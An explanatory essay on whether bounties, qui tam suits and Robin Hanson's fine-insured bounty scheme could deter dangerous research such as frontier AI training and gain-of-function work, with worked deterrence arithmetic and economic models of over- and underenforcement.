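# When bounties and private enforcement can police dangerous research

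## What counts as a bounty or private enforcement scheme?

A bounty is a payment, usually a share of the penalty, that the law promises to whoever reports or proves a violation. Private enforcement is broader and covers any arrangement in which people outside the government detect violations or bring cases, whether for a payment or for damages.

Most modern states leave law enforcement to salaried police, inspectors and prosecutors, but this is fairly recent. Beck (2026), in *Qui Tam Legislation and Article II*, traces the older practice to the fourteenth century, when the English Parliament began to let people who had not been injured sue those who broke certain statutes and keep some of the money. The American colonies and early states adopted the practice. It declined in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, partly because legislators decided that bounties made people cynical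 about law enforcement, and partly because governments had grown large enough to employ their own enforcers.

A few kinds of bounty and private enforcement schemes survive, and some writers have proposed new ones for dangerous research, meaning research whose conduct or result could cause harm on a very large scale. They mainly have in mind frontier AI development, which is the training of the most capable AI models, and gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Gain-of-function research is dangerous when it makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible.

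"Bounty" can mean quite different things in these discussions. We can distinguish four ways of enforcing a law by who finds the violation, who brings the case, and who gets paid.

### Four ways to pay private enforcers

Suppose a law forbids making an influenza virus more transmissible without a licence and sets the fine at $10 million per experiment. A private laboratory runs an unlicensed experiment of this kind and records it as routine vaccine work. A technician sees the real protocol.

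Under an informant reward, the technician's only role is to give information to a public agency, which decides whether to bring a case. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs such a programme. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions*, an informant must volunteer original information, in writing and directly to the agency, about a past, ongoing or imminent violation. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million, according to its *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. The technician would therefore receive $1 million to $3 million if the agency won and the laboratory paid in full, but nothing if the agency dropped the matter.

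Not every scheme for informants includes a bounty. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, define a whistleblower programme as a central office that receives and investigates tips and gives people an incentive to send them, such as money or protection. A law that only stopped the laboratory from sacking the technician would protect a whistleblower but offer no bounty.

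A qui tam suit lets the technician start the case herself, on the government's behalf. The name is short for a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself, according to a footnote in the Supreme Court's *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). The main surviving example is the False Claims Act, the American federal statute against fraud by government contractors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam*, the private plaintiff, called a relator, notifies the government, which has 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the relator can carry on alone. Only the first relator to file can claim, so a colleague who files the same suit a week later gets nothing.

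The Department of Justice (2011) puts the relator's share at 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government intervenes and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. Applied to the influenza statute, the share would be $1.5 million to $2.5 million with intervention and $2.5 million to $3 million without it. The main difference from an informant reward is that the relator can pursue the case even if the agency isn't interested, although the relator still needs the government's consent to settle or dismiss it.

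The Supreme Court has only partly settled whether Congress may let private people enforce federal law. In 2000 it accepted that a relator with no injury of her own can sue, but it did not address the objection that such suits take executive power away from the President. Three justices have since said the Court should look for a chance to do so. Beck thinks the objection fails on historical grounds. Pennsylvania, New York and Vermont all required their executives to see that the laws were faithfully executed, in much the same words the federal Constitution later used, and all three kept passing statutes that let private informers sue. People at the time regarded such a suit as the informer's own. The objection does not apply to informant rewards, because a public agency brings the case, or to state qui tam laws, because the clause at issue concerns only the federal government.

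A legislature can also give everyone a private right to sue for a fixed sum. The technician, a neighbour or a campaigner with no link to the laboratory could go to court, prove that the experiment took place without a licence, and collect, say, $50,000. No agency would review the complaint first. Many of the old English statutes worked roughly this way. The offender forfeited money, anyone could sue for it, and the plaintiff usually split the proceeds with the Crown but sometimes kept everything. Texas used the same approach in its law against abortion after a detectable fetal heartbeat. Beck explains that the legislature allowed enforcement only through forfeitures collected by private people in an effort to prevent constitutional challenges before any enforcement had begun. Beck groups these suits with qui tam suits as "popular enforcement", and historically the two are hard to separate.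 The useful difference here is that a qui tam relator shares the case with the government, while a plaintiff under a law like the Texan one does not.

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed letting bounty hunters handle a case from start to finish. As Landes and Posner (1974) summarise the plan in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, private people or firms investigate, catch the offender, prosecute, and keep the entire fine. A hunter who loses pays the defendant's legal expenses. In the influenza case, a specialist firm might notice odd purchases of laboratory supplies, track down former staff, build the case and collect the full $10 million. The technician could sell the firm what she knows at a price they agree on. Robin Hanson's fine-insured bounty, which he sketches in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, is another scheme of this kind, in which everyone also carries insurance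 against large fines.

Bounties and private enforcement have historical precedent. England had no public prosecutors for centuries, and Parliament and municipal authorities paid for the capture and conviction of offenders.

| Arrangement | Who finds the violation | Who brings the case | Who gets paid | The $10 million influenza case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informant reward | An informant, often an insider | A public agency, if it chooses | The informant takes a share, the government the rest | $1–3 million to the technician |
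| Qui tam suit | The relator | The relator, unless the government takes over | The relator takes a share, the government the rest | $1.5–3 million to the technician |
| Private right to sue for a fixed sum | Anyone | The same person | The plaintiff, sometimes after a split with the state | $50,000 to whoever sues |
| Bounty hunters | A hunter or a firm | The same hunter or firm | The hunter keeps the fine | $10 million to the firm |

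### Bug bounties, prizes and victims' suits

Software companies also offer bug bounties, in which they invite outsiders to look for security flaws in their products and pay for the flaws they can confirm. *AI Safety Bounties*, a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, considers doing the same for harmful behaviour in AI models. Its example is a 2022 contest in which OpenAI asked for feedback on ChatGPT, received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. Participants in such a programme don't accuse anyone of breaking a law. The company decides what is in scope, judges the entries and may keep them private, so a developer can exclude anything it wants to hide.

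The version Rethink Priorities prefers comes closer to law. An independent body or a government would define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and award members of the public prizes of up to $1 million for showing that a publicly accessible model crosses them. But this would be a legal bounty only if crossing a threshold were an offence.

Research prizes are easier to distinguish from bounties on dangerous research, because a prize pays people to do research that the sponsor wants, not to expose research that the state has forbidden.

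Suits by injured victims are harder to classify because they do enforce the law. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) uses "private enforcement" only for suits by people whom a violation has harmed or threatens to harm. Such suits draw on what the victim already knows, such as who broke a contract. But dangerous research may have no victims until it is too late. Nobody has a loss to claim for if the altered influenza virus never leaves the building, and people who catch it after an escape may have no idea where it came from. All four arrangements in the table can pay a stranger before anyone gets hurt.

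Some cases are borderline. In a class action, one lawyer pursues the small claims of many victims, who may hardly know that the case exists. Landes and Posner think this has the essential features of Becker and Stigler's bounty hunting. They also count blackmail as private enforcement, because the blackmailer discovers a violation and makes the violator pay for it. This is a very broad use of the term, but it shows a practical problem with bounties, which is that anyone with evidence worth a bounty also has something to sell to the offender.

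### The basic deterrence sum

The economic case for paying private enforcers starts from some simple arithmetic, which Polinsky and Shavell credit to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and, in its modern form, to Becker in 1968. Let *p* be the detection probability, the chance that someone finds and punishes a given violation. Let *f* be the fine and *g* the offender's gain. The expected penalty is *p* × *f*, and an offender who weighs only average outcomes will break the law when

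*g* > *p* × *f*.

Suppose the laboratory expects to gain $2 million from a head start on its competitors. With a fine of $10 million and a 10 percent chance of punishment, the expected penalty is $1 million, so the experiment looks worthwhile. The legislature could raise the fine above $20 million, or keep the fine the same and try to raise the chance of punishment above 20 percent. If a reward leads the technician to report the experiment and the chance rises to 30 percent, the expected penalty becomes $3 million, and the laboratory can expect to lose $1 million by going ahead.

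By the same reasoning, if a violation does harm *h* and is punished with probability *p*, the fine must be *h* ÷ *p* for the expected penalty to equal the harm. An experiment with an expected harm of $5 million and a 10 percent chance of punishment would call for a fine of $50 million. But a laboratory with only $20 million in assets cannot pay that, so at 10 percent its expected penalty never exceeds $2 million. The chance of punishment would have to reach 25 percent to raise the expected penalty to $5 million. Once the fine equals everything the offender owns, only better detection, which a bounty pays for, can raise the expected penalty further (prison aside).

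The calculation overstates the punishment needed to deter people who dislike risk, because a small chance of ruin weighs on them more than its average cost. It also treats *p* and *f* as independent, which is roughly right for a public agency on a fixed budget but wrong for bounty hunters. In Landes and Posner's model, a larger fine makes each conviction more valuable to the hunters, so they spend more on each offender and the chance of punishment rises with the fine.

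### Four features that might decide whether a scheme works

Some offences seem better suited to paid private enforcement than others. Four features of the forbidden activity recur as possible reasons. The list combines ideas from separate literatures and is not any one author's test.

A reward buys information, which is worth little if an inspector already has it but useful when the state cannot easily see the violation. Polinsky and Shavell consider rewarding people other than victims, such as the violator's friends, when victims cannot tell who harmed them. Beri and Baker apply similar reasoning to AI rules, and at least 90 percent of the 30 whistleblowers they studied were employees of the organisation at fault.

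Only a few people or organisations may be capable of the activity, and they may be easy to identify. Proposals to use bounties against AI development emphasise this. *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent* argues that few people can advance AI at all, that they can hardly do so without making someone suspicious, and that each extra coworker is another possible informant. Extinction Bounties, a website that advocates such schemes, adds that the necessary equipment and staff leave traces. Monitoring should be cheaper when there are few suspects.

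Statutes may differ in how exactly they can define what they prohibit. Landes and Posner observe that legal rules almost always cover some conduct the legislature never meant to forbid, and that public agencies deal with this by overlooking harmless breaches. Someone paid for each conviction has no reason to overlook them, so a loosely drafted statute could do more damage when private parties enforce it.

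Finally, the possible harm may be too large for anyone to compensate. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth, so the offender is underdeterred when the harm is large enough. Extinction Bounties suggests that even a fine of all the money in the world might feel lenient for ending the human race. Harm on that scale makes it more urgent to catch a violation early, but the reward still has to come from what the offender or an insurer can pay.

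## How would a fine-insured bounty on dangerous research work?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would require everyone to buy insurance against large fines, because some offenders can't pay them. *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* (2018) presents this as a reform of criminal law in general and doesn't mention AI or pathogens. Other writers have since adapted the idea to dangerous research.

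Hanson would make three changes together. Everyone would carry liability insurance large enough to cover their fines, up to a limit of at least a few million dollars. Fines would replace prison for every offence except going uninsured, which would still need a harsher punishment. Private bounty hunters would replace police detectives and public prosecutors. The hunters would work much as in Becker and Stigler's plan, except that they would earn a set bounty for a conviction rather than the whole fine.

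Legislatures would still define crimes, and courts would still decide guilt. Hanson's complaint is mainly about the police, who work for the same employer and can easily cover for one another. Competing bounty hunters would find this harder, because any of them could collect a bounty by exposing another.

In *Who Vouches For You?*, a shorter version of the proposal, Hanson argues that insurance against fines wouldn't make crime cheaper. The insurer pays whatever the client can't, then punishes the client as their contract provides. In return for a lower premium, a client might agree to prison or exile after a conviction, to a curfew before any conviction, to let the insurer read his emails, or to share the punishment if a friend offends. Because the insurer bears the cost of each conviction, it has a reason to look for the terms that prevent convictions at the lowest cost.

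Parts of this idea are much older. Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* cites the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, who in 1975 imagined insurers compensating crime victims and then tracking down the criminals to recover the money. Hanson would insure potential offenders instead, so that a bounty hunter who wins in court can count on being paid.

### Setting the fine and the bounty

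In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson starts from the fine in the basic deterrence sum, the harm of one more offence divided by the detection probability, and adds the costs of enforcement, *c*:

*f* = *h* ÷ *p* + *c*.

Suppose a legislature bans training AI models above some level of capability. It puts the expected harm of one more illegal training run at $20 million, the chance of catching it at 50 percent, and the enforcement costs at $10 million. The fine is then $20 million ÷ 0.5 + $10 million, or $50 million.

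The size of the fine determines how much effort the developer and its insurer should put into preventing a violation. The bounty is set separately and determines how much effort hunters should put into finding one, so a legislature could offer more for offences that are hard to detect. Hanson also suggests letting the bounty grow with the time since the offence, so that easy cases cost little and hard ones eventually attract a hunter.

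Hanson expects the fine to be larger than the bounty. If anyone can become a hunter, new hunters should keep entering until the average cost of a successful hunt is close to the bounty. The fine has to cover all the harm the offence does to society, which includes that cost, the direct damage and whatever insurers spend on prevention. He adds that the gap between fine and bounty should be large, because if the bounty made up most of the fine, most of the harm would come from the effort to catch offenders, and legalising the activity might do less damage. In the AI example, a $10 million bounty would match the hunters' average costs and be a fifth of the fine.

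A badly chosen gap between the fine and the bounty can create offences. If the bounty exceeded the fine, an offender and a hunter could stage a violation and share the profit. In his slides, *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, Hanson also warns that if the fine exceeds the bounty and the victims' compensation combined, the government makes money on each conviction and has a reason to encourage crime. He proposes separating the officials who set fines and bounties from those who spend the revenue. When the fine is far above the bounty, the hunter and the offender can also both gain by settling in secret.

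### Adapting the scheme to AI

The essay on fine-insured bounties as an AI deterrent starts with a small version, in which Arkansas fines anyone who tries to advance AI $1,000 and gives the money to whoever turned them in. The essay calls the scheme hare-brained and the $1,000 figure arbitrary. A vague suspicion won't win a case in court, but it can still affect the premium for insurance against the fine. Someone who keeps buying graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, might pay more for cover, much as a driver with a history of running red lights does. People with weak evidence could then sell it to insurers.

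The Extinction Bounties website has a more developed plan, which applies only to research that could end civilisation. The site argues that Hanson's scheme is too powerful for everyday offences, where some discretion and the occasional warning are good. In the site's *The Goal*, existing AI models and products built on them appear to be safe from fines, but training a more powerful model would probably lead to one. The site would leave the exact boundary "a little fuzzy".

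The narrower scope changes the insurance. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* leaves open whether anyone should have to buy it, and proposes jail for offenders who run out of money. The site says careful, well-paid engineers would buy cover anyway. Perhaps most would, but people planning an illegal project have the least reason to involve an insurer. Voluntary insurance would also weaken the guarantee that someone can pay the fine, a guarantee the site elsewhere lists as a main advantage of the scheme.

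Extinction Bounties also departs from Hanson's formula. If we value a life at $10 million and multiply by 8.2 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $82 billion, even before dividing by the detection probability. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* concludes that such fines are far too large to be credible. It suggests that $1 million per person would be enough, because people able to build frontier AI have plenty of other career options. A rich backer might pay this and carry on in secret, so hunters could file a new claim for each further period of work, possibly each day. Daily claims against a team of 50 would come to $50 million a day.

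Hanson's fines equal the social harm, so people can still go ahead when the activity is worth more to them than the harm it does. Extinction Bounties instead proposes fines to deter everyone, so they only need to be larger than potential offenders would accept, provided that hunters catch offenders quickly.

### An illegal training run

Suppose a developer with 60 employees is considering an illegal training run under Hanson's rules, with compulsory insurance, a $50 million fine and a $10 million bounty. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* uses the same fine and bounty in its example of a laboratory secretly training a dangerous model.

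The developer needs insurance before it can operate. An underwriter would probably ask which chips it has bought or rented, who can start a large training run, and what its staff worked on before. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* predicts that insurers will also require logs and live data from the equipment. In its fictional example, an underwriter wants the power to shut down a company's fermenter remotely. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a remote off switch for its computing cluster.

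An honest developer has a reason to share its logs, since doing so distinguishes it from developers with something to hide. As more honest developers accept monitoring, those that refuse look worse as a group and pay higher premiums.

The basic premium is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Extinction Bounties' *The Hook* gives the example of a $1,000 fine for littering, which an insurer can cover for $10 a year only if fewer than 1 percent of its customers offend. Insuring against a $50 million fine would cost $50,000 a year if the annual chance of conviction were one in a thousand, and $10 million if it were one in five, before adding the insurer's own costs. An insurer that thought the chance was one in five might well refuse. According to Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?*, bounty hunters would take an insurer's withdrawal as a sign that a client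 deserved attention.

Suppose the developer gets cheap insurance by promising to train only small models, then starts the illegal run in a rented data centre that its insurer doesn't monitor. An engineer notices that the run is far larger than anything the company has declared. She can keep quiet, warn the insurer, bring the case herself, or sell her evidence to a professional hunter. Keeping quiet is risky because any colleague who knows about the run might report it first. If the law also fined each participant $1 million, as Extinction Bounties suggests, she would then owe that as well. Selling the evidence would probably bring her less than the full $10 million, but the hunter would pay for the lawyers and bear the loss if the court acquitted the developer.

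Several hunters may want to bring the same case. Hanson considers giving priority to whoever files first, holding an auction, or waiting until a betting market gives one of them a good chance of winning. The court then hears both sides. If it convicts, the insurer makes sure the $50 million gets paid, the hunter receives $10 million, and the engineer keeps the price she agreed. The other $40 million stays with the state, since there are no victims to compensate yet. The insurer can then impose whatever punishments the developer accepted in its contract.

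Hunters earn nothing until someone has broken the law, and Hanson admits that a hunter who sees a crime coming might wait for it to happen. He would normally like hunters to sell a warning to the insurer. But where the fine is much larger than the bounty, he would restrict contact between them to prevent secret deals, and rely on insurers to notice trouble themselves. Waiting could do more harm with a training run than with a single burglary, because the dangerous model may already exist by the time the hunter reports it. A bounty that grows over time would make waiting more attractive, although a hunter with rivals can't wait for long. The legislature could reduce the problem by making it an offence to start or prepare the run.

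### Turning yourself in

The developer might also report its own run. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* would deliberately let offenders collect the bounty on themselves. In its example, a drug dealer and his two runners report themselves along with their supplier and customers. They get the money for their own fines back and become immune to claims by anyone else. Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* applies the same reasoning to someone running banned AI experiments who expects his teammates to report him.

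Hanson disagrees, and would pay no bounty and lower the fine if the offender or the insurer comes forward quickly. His formula raises the fine above the harm to account for the chance that an offender escapes and the cost of catching him, and neither applies to a prompt confession. In the example, *p* rises to about 1 and *c* falls to about zero, so the fine drops from $50 million to $20 million.

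| What happens | Fine | Bounty to the offender | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hunter proves the violation | $50 million | None | $50 million |
| The offender confesses, Hanson's rule | $20 million | None | $20 million |
| The offender claims a fixed $10 million bounty | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| The offender claims the whole fine as the bounty | $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |

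The last row describes the Arkansas proposal, whose author notes that paying the fine to yourself makes it much easier to get away with the offence. Insurance makes this worse, because if the insurer pays the fine and the developer collects the bounty, the developer profits from its own offence unless the policy rules this out.

Extinction Bounties answers that the trick works only once, because the confession stays on record, insurers raise the offender's premiums, and employers in the field avoid him. This might deter a researcher who hopes for a long career, but it is a weaker deterrent for someone who needs only one successful run, particularly if he can keep the model afterwards.

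Hanson's rule seems better for AI training, because his lower fine rewards coming forward early and still makes the developer pay for the full expected harm. Rewarding confession also has some merit, since people who can recover their own fines have less reason to protect the group. But under Hanson's rule the engineer could presumably still earn the bounty on her employer, and would lose only any bounty on herself.

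### Would the insurer report its client?

Extinction Bounties expects insurers to act as private regulators. It cites aviation, where underwriters have refused to cover airlines that neglect maintenance or training. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that researchers have documented both successes and failures in insurers' attempts to reduce harm. The market for AI cover is also young. According to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, while start-ups and a few specialists try to fill the gap. Trout works for a company in this market.

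A reader of *Who Vouches For You?* raised a more basic problem. The insurer loses money only if a court convicts its client, so it may prefer to delete incriminating logs or never collect them, and it even has a reason to help the client escape. The reader compared this to companies that routinely destroy old documents so that nobody can use them in court.

Hanson's lower fine for confession also applies to insurers, which can give them a reason to report. Suppose the insurer discovers the illegal run. Reporting it costs $20 million, while keeping quiet carries a 50 percent chance of a $50 million fine, or $25 million on average, so the insurer should report. But if this developer hides its work unusually well and the chance of detection is only 20 percent, keeping quiet costs $10 million on average, so the insurer does better by not reporting.

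Hanson would let clients choose among several levels of privacy. Those who chose more privacy would face larger fines, to make up for the lower chance of catching them. At a detection probability of 20 percent, his formula gives a fine of $110 million. Keeping quiet would then cost the insurer $22 million on average, again more than reporting.

Adjusting the fine for privacy requires estimating how much crime each level of privacy conceals. Hanson suggests dividing the country into about 100 regions and, every ten years or so, forcing one randomly chosen region to accept the lowest level. Betting markets would predict each region's crime rate with and without this change, and the ratio of the two rates would set the adjustment. The method might work for burglary, but illegal training runs would probably be too rare, and too concentrated in a few companies, for a useful estimate.

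### Profit and judges

Other readers objected to mixing profit with criminal justice. One argued that the profit motive multiplies any existing injustice, citing American private prisons. A corrupt police officer may torture suspects, but he isn't paid extra for doing so.

Hanson argues that public enforcement has bad financial incentives too, since governments collect fines and benefit from prison labour. Under his scheme, bounty hunters would have to pay for any harm they caused while pursuing a suspect, and their rivals could earn bounties by exposing them. To discourage faked evidence, he would keep the courts sceptical and treat faking it as a serious crime. He would also make fines rise with wealth, so that rich offenders couldn't treat them as a minor expense. A flat fine of $50 million would be a much smaller burden for the largest AI companies than for a start-up.

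The same reader thought the scheme relied too heavily on judges, who have sometimes let murderers go free out of political or ethnic loyalty, and a bounty can't help if the judge won't convict. Hanson accepts that judges would keep their discretion and treats court reform as a separate task. But his proposal could make judges more important than they are now, because he suggests it might be safe to drop juries and lower the standard of proof if competing hunters replaced a powerful state prosecutor. The verdict on an engineer accused of an illegal training run could then depend on one judge's understanding of very technical evidence, presented by a hunter who would make $10 million from a conviction.

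Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole. Extinction Bounties' *Next Steps* calls it "not untested" because parts of it already exist in law and insurance. Governments do pay informants and require drivers to buy liability insurance, but that is little evidence of how bounty hunters and insurers would behave when hunters are paid from fines that insurers must cover. Extinction Bounties acknowledges that the American reward programmes it praises don't involve insurers. It recommends small pilots, perhaps in one state or industry, on offences with measurable harm and clear legal boundaries, before anyone tries the scheme on AI.

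## When do paid private enforcers do better than a public agency?

The modern debate began when Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed letting bounty hunters keep the fines. One of their main worries was bribery. A salaried inspector gains little from reporting a laboratory that owes a $10 million fine, and the laboratory would willingly pay him $1 million not to report it. The state can respond by punishing inspectors who enforce the law weakly or by rewarding those who succeed. According to *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), Becker and Stigler preferred rewards. A bounty hunter who keeps the whole $10 million fine has no reason to accept a $1 million bribe.

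The same sum then determines both what offenders lose and what hunters earn. Landes and Posner argued that no single sum works well for both purposes.

### Why hunters can enforce too much

Suppose an offence does harm of 100. To save on enforcement, the legislature has an agency catch only one offender in ten and sets the fine at 1,000. The expected penalty is then 100, which still equals the harm.

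Suppose bounty hunters keep the whole fine of 1,000, and a conviction costs 200 when enforcers catch only one offender in ten. A hunter then makes a profit of 800 on each conviction, which attracts other hunters. As they compete, they spend more on each offender, until the average conviction costs 1,000 and nobody makes a profit. If they are catching half of all offenders by then, the expected penalty has risen from 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to 0.5 × 1,000 = 500.

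This is too high. Someone who would gain 300 from the act now avoids it, although it would do only 100 of harm, so society loses 200. The hunters also spend an average of 500 for every offence committed, which is five times the harm it does, whereas the agency spent 20.

Landes and Posner call this the overenforcement theorem. In most markets a higher price rightly attracts more production, because it means people value the product more. But the legislature raised the fine to reduce spending on enforcement, and the higher fine leads bounty hunters to increase it.

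The legislature could lower the fine to about 447. If the detection probability falls in proportion, to about 22 percent, the expected penalty returns to 100. But hunters would still spend about 100 per offence, five times as much as the agency. A single firm with exclusive rights would hunt less than competing firms do, because it would realise that catching more offenders leaves fewer to catch. In Landes and Posner's model, it would still enforce too much.

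A better solution is to set the bounty separately from the fine, as Hanson does. With a fine of 1,000 and a bounty of 200, hunters stop entering once they catch one offender in ten, and the state keeps the other 800. Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, showed that a suitable bounty can achieve or come very close to the best outcome when hunters compete and cost less than the agency. Becker and Stigler had already suggested taxing hunters, which has much the same effect.

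However, this brings back the bribery that private enforcement was supposed to prevent, because the offender and the hunter can secretly settle for anything between 200 and 1,000. Landes and Posner expect competition to help, since an offender who pays off one hunter can still face another. Competition helps less if the first hunter has the only evidence, which seems quite likely when only one technician has seen the real protocol.

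Landes and Posner compare hunters with an ideal agency, and they admit that real agencies may do worse. Governments have sometimes enforced tax law more harshly against their political opponents, whereas hunters would pursue anyone they could profitably convict. But an agency with a small budget may be doing what the legislature wants. The American tax authority repeatedly told Congress that extra money for enforcement would more than pay for itself, and Congress kept refusing to provide it. Landes and Posner think such limits make sense as a way to avoid overenforcement.

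Private enforcement looks best in their account when finding the offender costs almost nothing, as with a broken contract, because the legislature then doesn't need to inflate the penalty. Secret research is close to the opposite case, since finding the offender is expensive.

### When hunters enforce too little

Polinsky found that private enforcement can also deter too little, particularly when the harm is large. If an offence is harmful enough, society should deter almost everyone who might commit it, but then few people pay fines. Private enforcers need that money to cover their costs, while a public agency can cover its losses from taxes.

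Suppose 100 laboratories could each run a forbidden experiment. Each has $10 million, so that is the largest fine it can pay. Their possible gains from the experiment are spread evenly between zero and $10 million. Raising the probability of detection by one percentage point costs $2.5 million. These figures are in the same proportions as those in an example from Polinsky's paper.

| Detection probability | Laboratories that go ahead | Laboratories caught | Fines collected | Cost of enforcement | Hunters' profit |
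|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | $250 million | $125 million | $125 million |
| 75% | 25 | About 19 | $187.5 million | $187.5 million | Zero |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | $90 million | $225 million | –$135 million |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | Zero | $250 million | –$250 million |

At 50 percent, hunting is profitable and more hunters join. They stop at 75 percent, when a quarter of the laboratories still break the law, because going further would lose them money. A public agency could continue, and in this model it should aim to catch everyone if each experiment does at least $12.5 million of harm.

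Polinsky also found that a public agency can be the better choice even if it is much less efficient than private enforcers. In one of his examples, the agency's costs are twice those of a private monopoly, and the costs of competing hunters fall in between. The monopoly is best for offences that do little harm, competing hunters for moderate harm, and the agency for severe harm.

This contradicts Landes and Posner less than it might seem to, because they mention in a footnote that their theorem may fail if the largest fine offenders can pay is small compared with the cost of enforcement. Hunters are likely to enforce too much when offenders can pay fines far above the harm, and too little when the harm far exceeds what offenders can pay. Dangerous research seems much closer to the second situation.

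The government could use taxes to pay hunters more than the fine. In the example, a detection probability of 90 percent would require a bounty of $25 million for each laboratory caught. A probability of 99 percent would require $250 million, because only one laboratory would still be breaking the law. Bounties this far above the fine would also encourage the staged violations that Hanson's scheme has to avoid. Landes and Posner cite bounties on coyotes and other pests, which led some people to breed the animals and others to pass off dogs' ears as coyotes'.

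Even an unlimited bounty may not motivate a firm with exclusive enforcement rights to deter everyone. The firm would then have nobody to catch, so it would rather let some offences continue. Polinsky showed that no bounty can solve this problem if every potential offender can be deterred. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* strengthens his argument with a full account of how much monitoring a government can induce when enforcers expect deterrence to reduce their revenue.

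### What changes if society wants no violations at all?

Landes and Posner assume that society should tolerate some offences, because preventing the last few would cost more than it is worth. They set aside the case in which the right number of offences is zero, but a legislature may want no experiments that could start a pandemic and no training runs that could produce an uncontrollable AI model.

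Overenforcement is then less of a problem for the forbidden act itself. In the example with a harm of 100, deterring someone who would gain 300 was a mistake. If the harm were 100 million, deterring them would be a success, even if the expected penalty were much higher than necessary.

Bounty hunters could still waste a lot of money. Five firms might separately analyse the same laboratory's purchases. If only the first to file can collect, firms also have a reason to file early complaints with little evidence, then sell their place in line to someone who has more. Landes and Posner expect both kinds of waste when nobody owns the right to pursue an offender.

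Overenforcement can also deter lawful research. Suppose a vaccine laboratory works legally with influenza strains that resemble forbidden ones. Under a public agency, it has a 1 percent chance of wrongly receiving a $10 million fine, an expected cost of $100,000. If bounty hunters bring five times as many cases and courts make mistakes at the same rate, the expected cost rises to $500,000. The laboratory might then abandon a project worth $300,000. A loosely drafted ban would make this worse, since hunters have little reason to overlook harmless breaches.

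Landes and Posner are less worried about hunters who deliberately frame innocent people. They argue that true accusations are usually cheaper to prove, and that public prosecutors also fabricate or suppress evidence. But they expect more honest mistakes under private enforcement for a given fine, because hunters bring more cases.

A more serious problem with using bounties to enforce a total ban is that success can put the bounty hunters out of business. If a firm that employs virologists and buys data on laboratory supplies deterred every illegal experiment for five years, it would earn no bounties but still have to pay its staff. It would eventually close, and laboratories might notice that nobody was monitoring them.

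For burglary this might correct itself, because more burglaries would attract bounty hunters back. With dangerous pathogens, the first new violation could be the one that causes a pandemic. Polinsky makes a similar point about standby costs, noting that keeping everyone law-abiding may require police on street corners even when there are no criminals to arrest.

Hanson's insurers might pay some of these costs, since they collect premiums even in years without convictions. But premiums should fall as convictions become rare, and an insurer has little reason to watch a laboratory that isn't its client.

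### Should governments pay for vigilance instead?

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a version of this problem in AI regulation. It starts from an earlier proposal for regulatory markets, where governments set safety targets and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Competition for business might encourage these regulators to develop better ways of testing AI systems.

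In the model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection. The companies observe this choice and decide whether to take safety precautions. A company that skips them can develop AI faster than its competitors, but it risks a disaster and has to slow down if a regulator catches it. Some companies always take precautions, some never do, and others do so only when their regulator has good detection.

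The government can pay regulators in two ways. Under "bounty incentives", it pays a regulator only when the regulator catches an unsafe company. Under "vigilant incentives", it pays the regulator by default but takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company.

In the main example, good detection costs a regulator 1 unit and catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time. Poor detection costs nothing and catches nobody. The government's payment is 1.2 units. Suppose the companies behave safely only when they have a good regulator:

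- With bounties, a good regulator deters everyone, catches nobody and loses 1 unit. A poor regulator breaks even, so it has no reason to improve.
- With vigilant incentives, a good regulator keeps the payment and makes 0.2 units. A poor one misses the unsafe companies, loses the payment and breaks even.

In this example, the bounty doesn't cover the cost of good detection even when companies are always unsafe, because a good regulator expects to earn only 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 units. A larger bounty could cover that cost, but only until the companies learned to behave, because the regulator would then have nobody to catch.

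Bova and colleagues then modelled how 50 regulators and 50 companies would behave over time if they tended to copy their more successful peers. They focused mainly on cases where society would prefer companies to be safe but competition pushes them to take risks. With bounties, regulators stopped investing and companies remained unsafe. With vigilant incentives, many regulators invested and companies were safer, although some unsafe behaviour survived. If companies become safe whatever their regulator does, regulators can save money by investing less, which lets unsafe companies return.

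Larger payments for vigilance improve detection but can also lead regulators to slow down companies whose risks are worth taking. Bova and colleagues think this drawback matters less when AI would do a lot of harm to people outside the companies, which could justify larger payments.

The paper presents a theoretical model without field data. It assumes that the government can force every company to work with a regulator, and it leaves out the possibility that companies bribe or capture their regulators. Vigilant incentives also depend on someone discovering what the regulators missed, so the government must still be able to monitor AI companies itself.

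Bova and colleagues also consider a government that regulates AI companies directly and detects violations as well as private regulators do. It eliminates unsafe behaviour where society wants safety, which the private regulators don't quite manage. Bova and colleagues still prefer a regulatory market when the risks are uncertain, because the government also punishes companies for risks that society would accept. But that reason is much weaker if the research should stop altogether.

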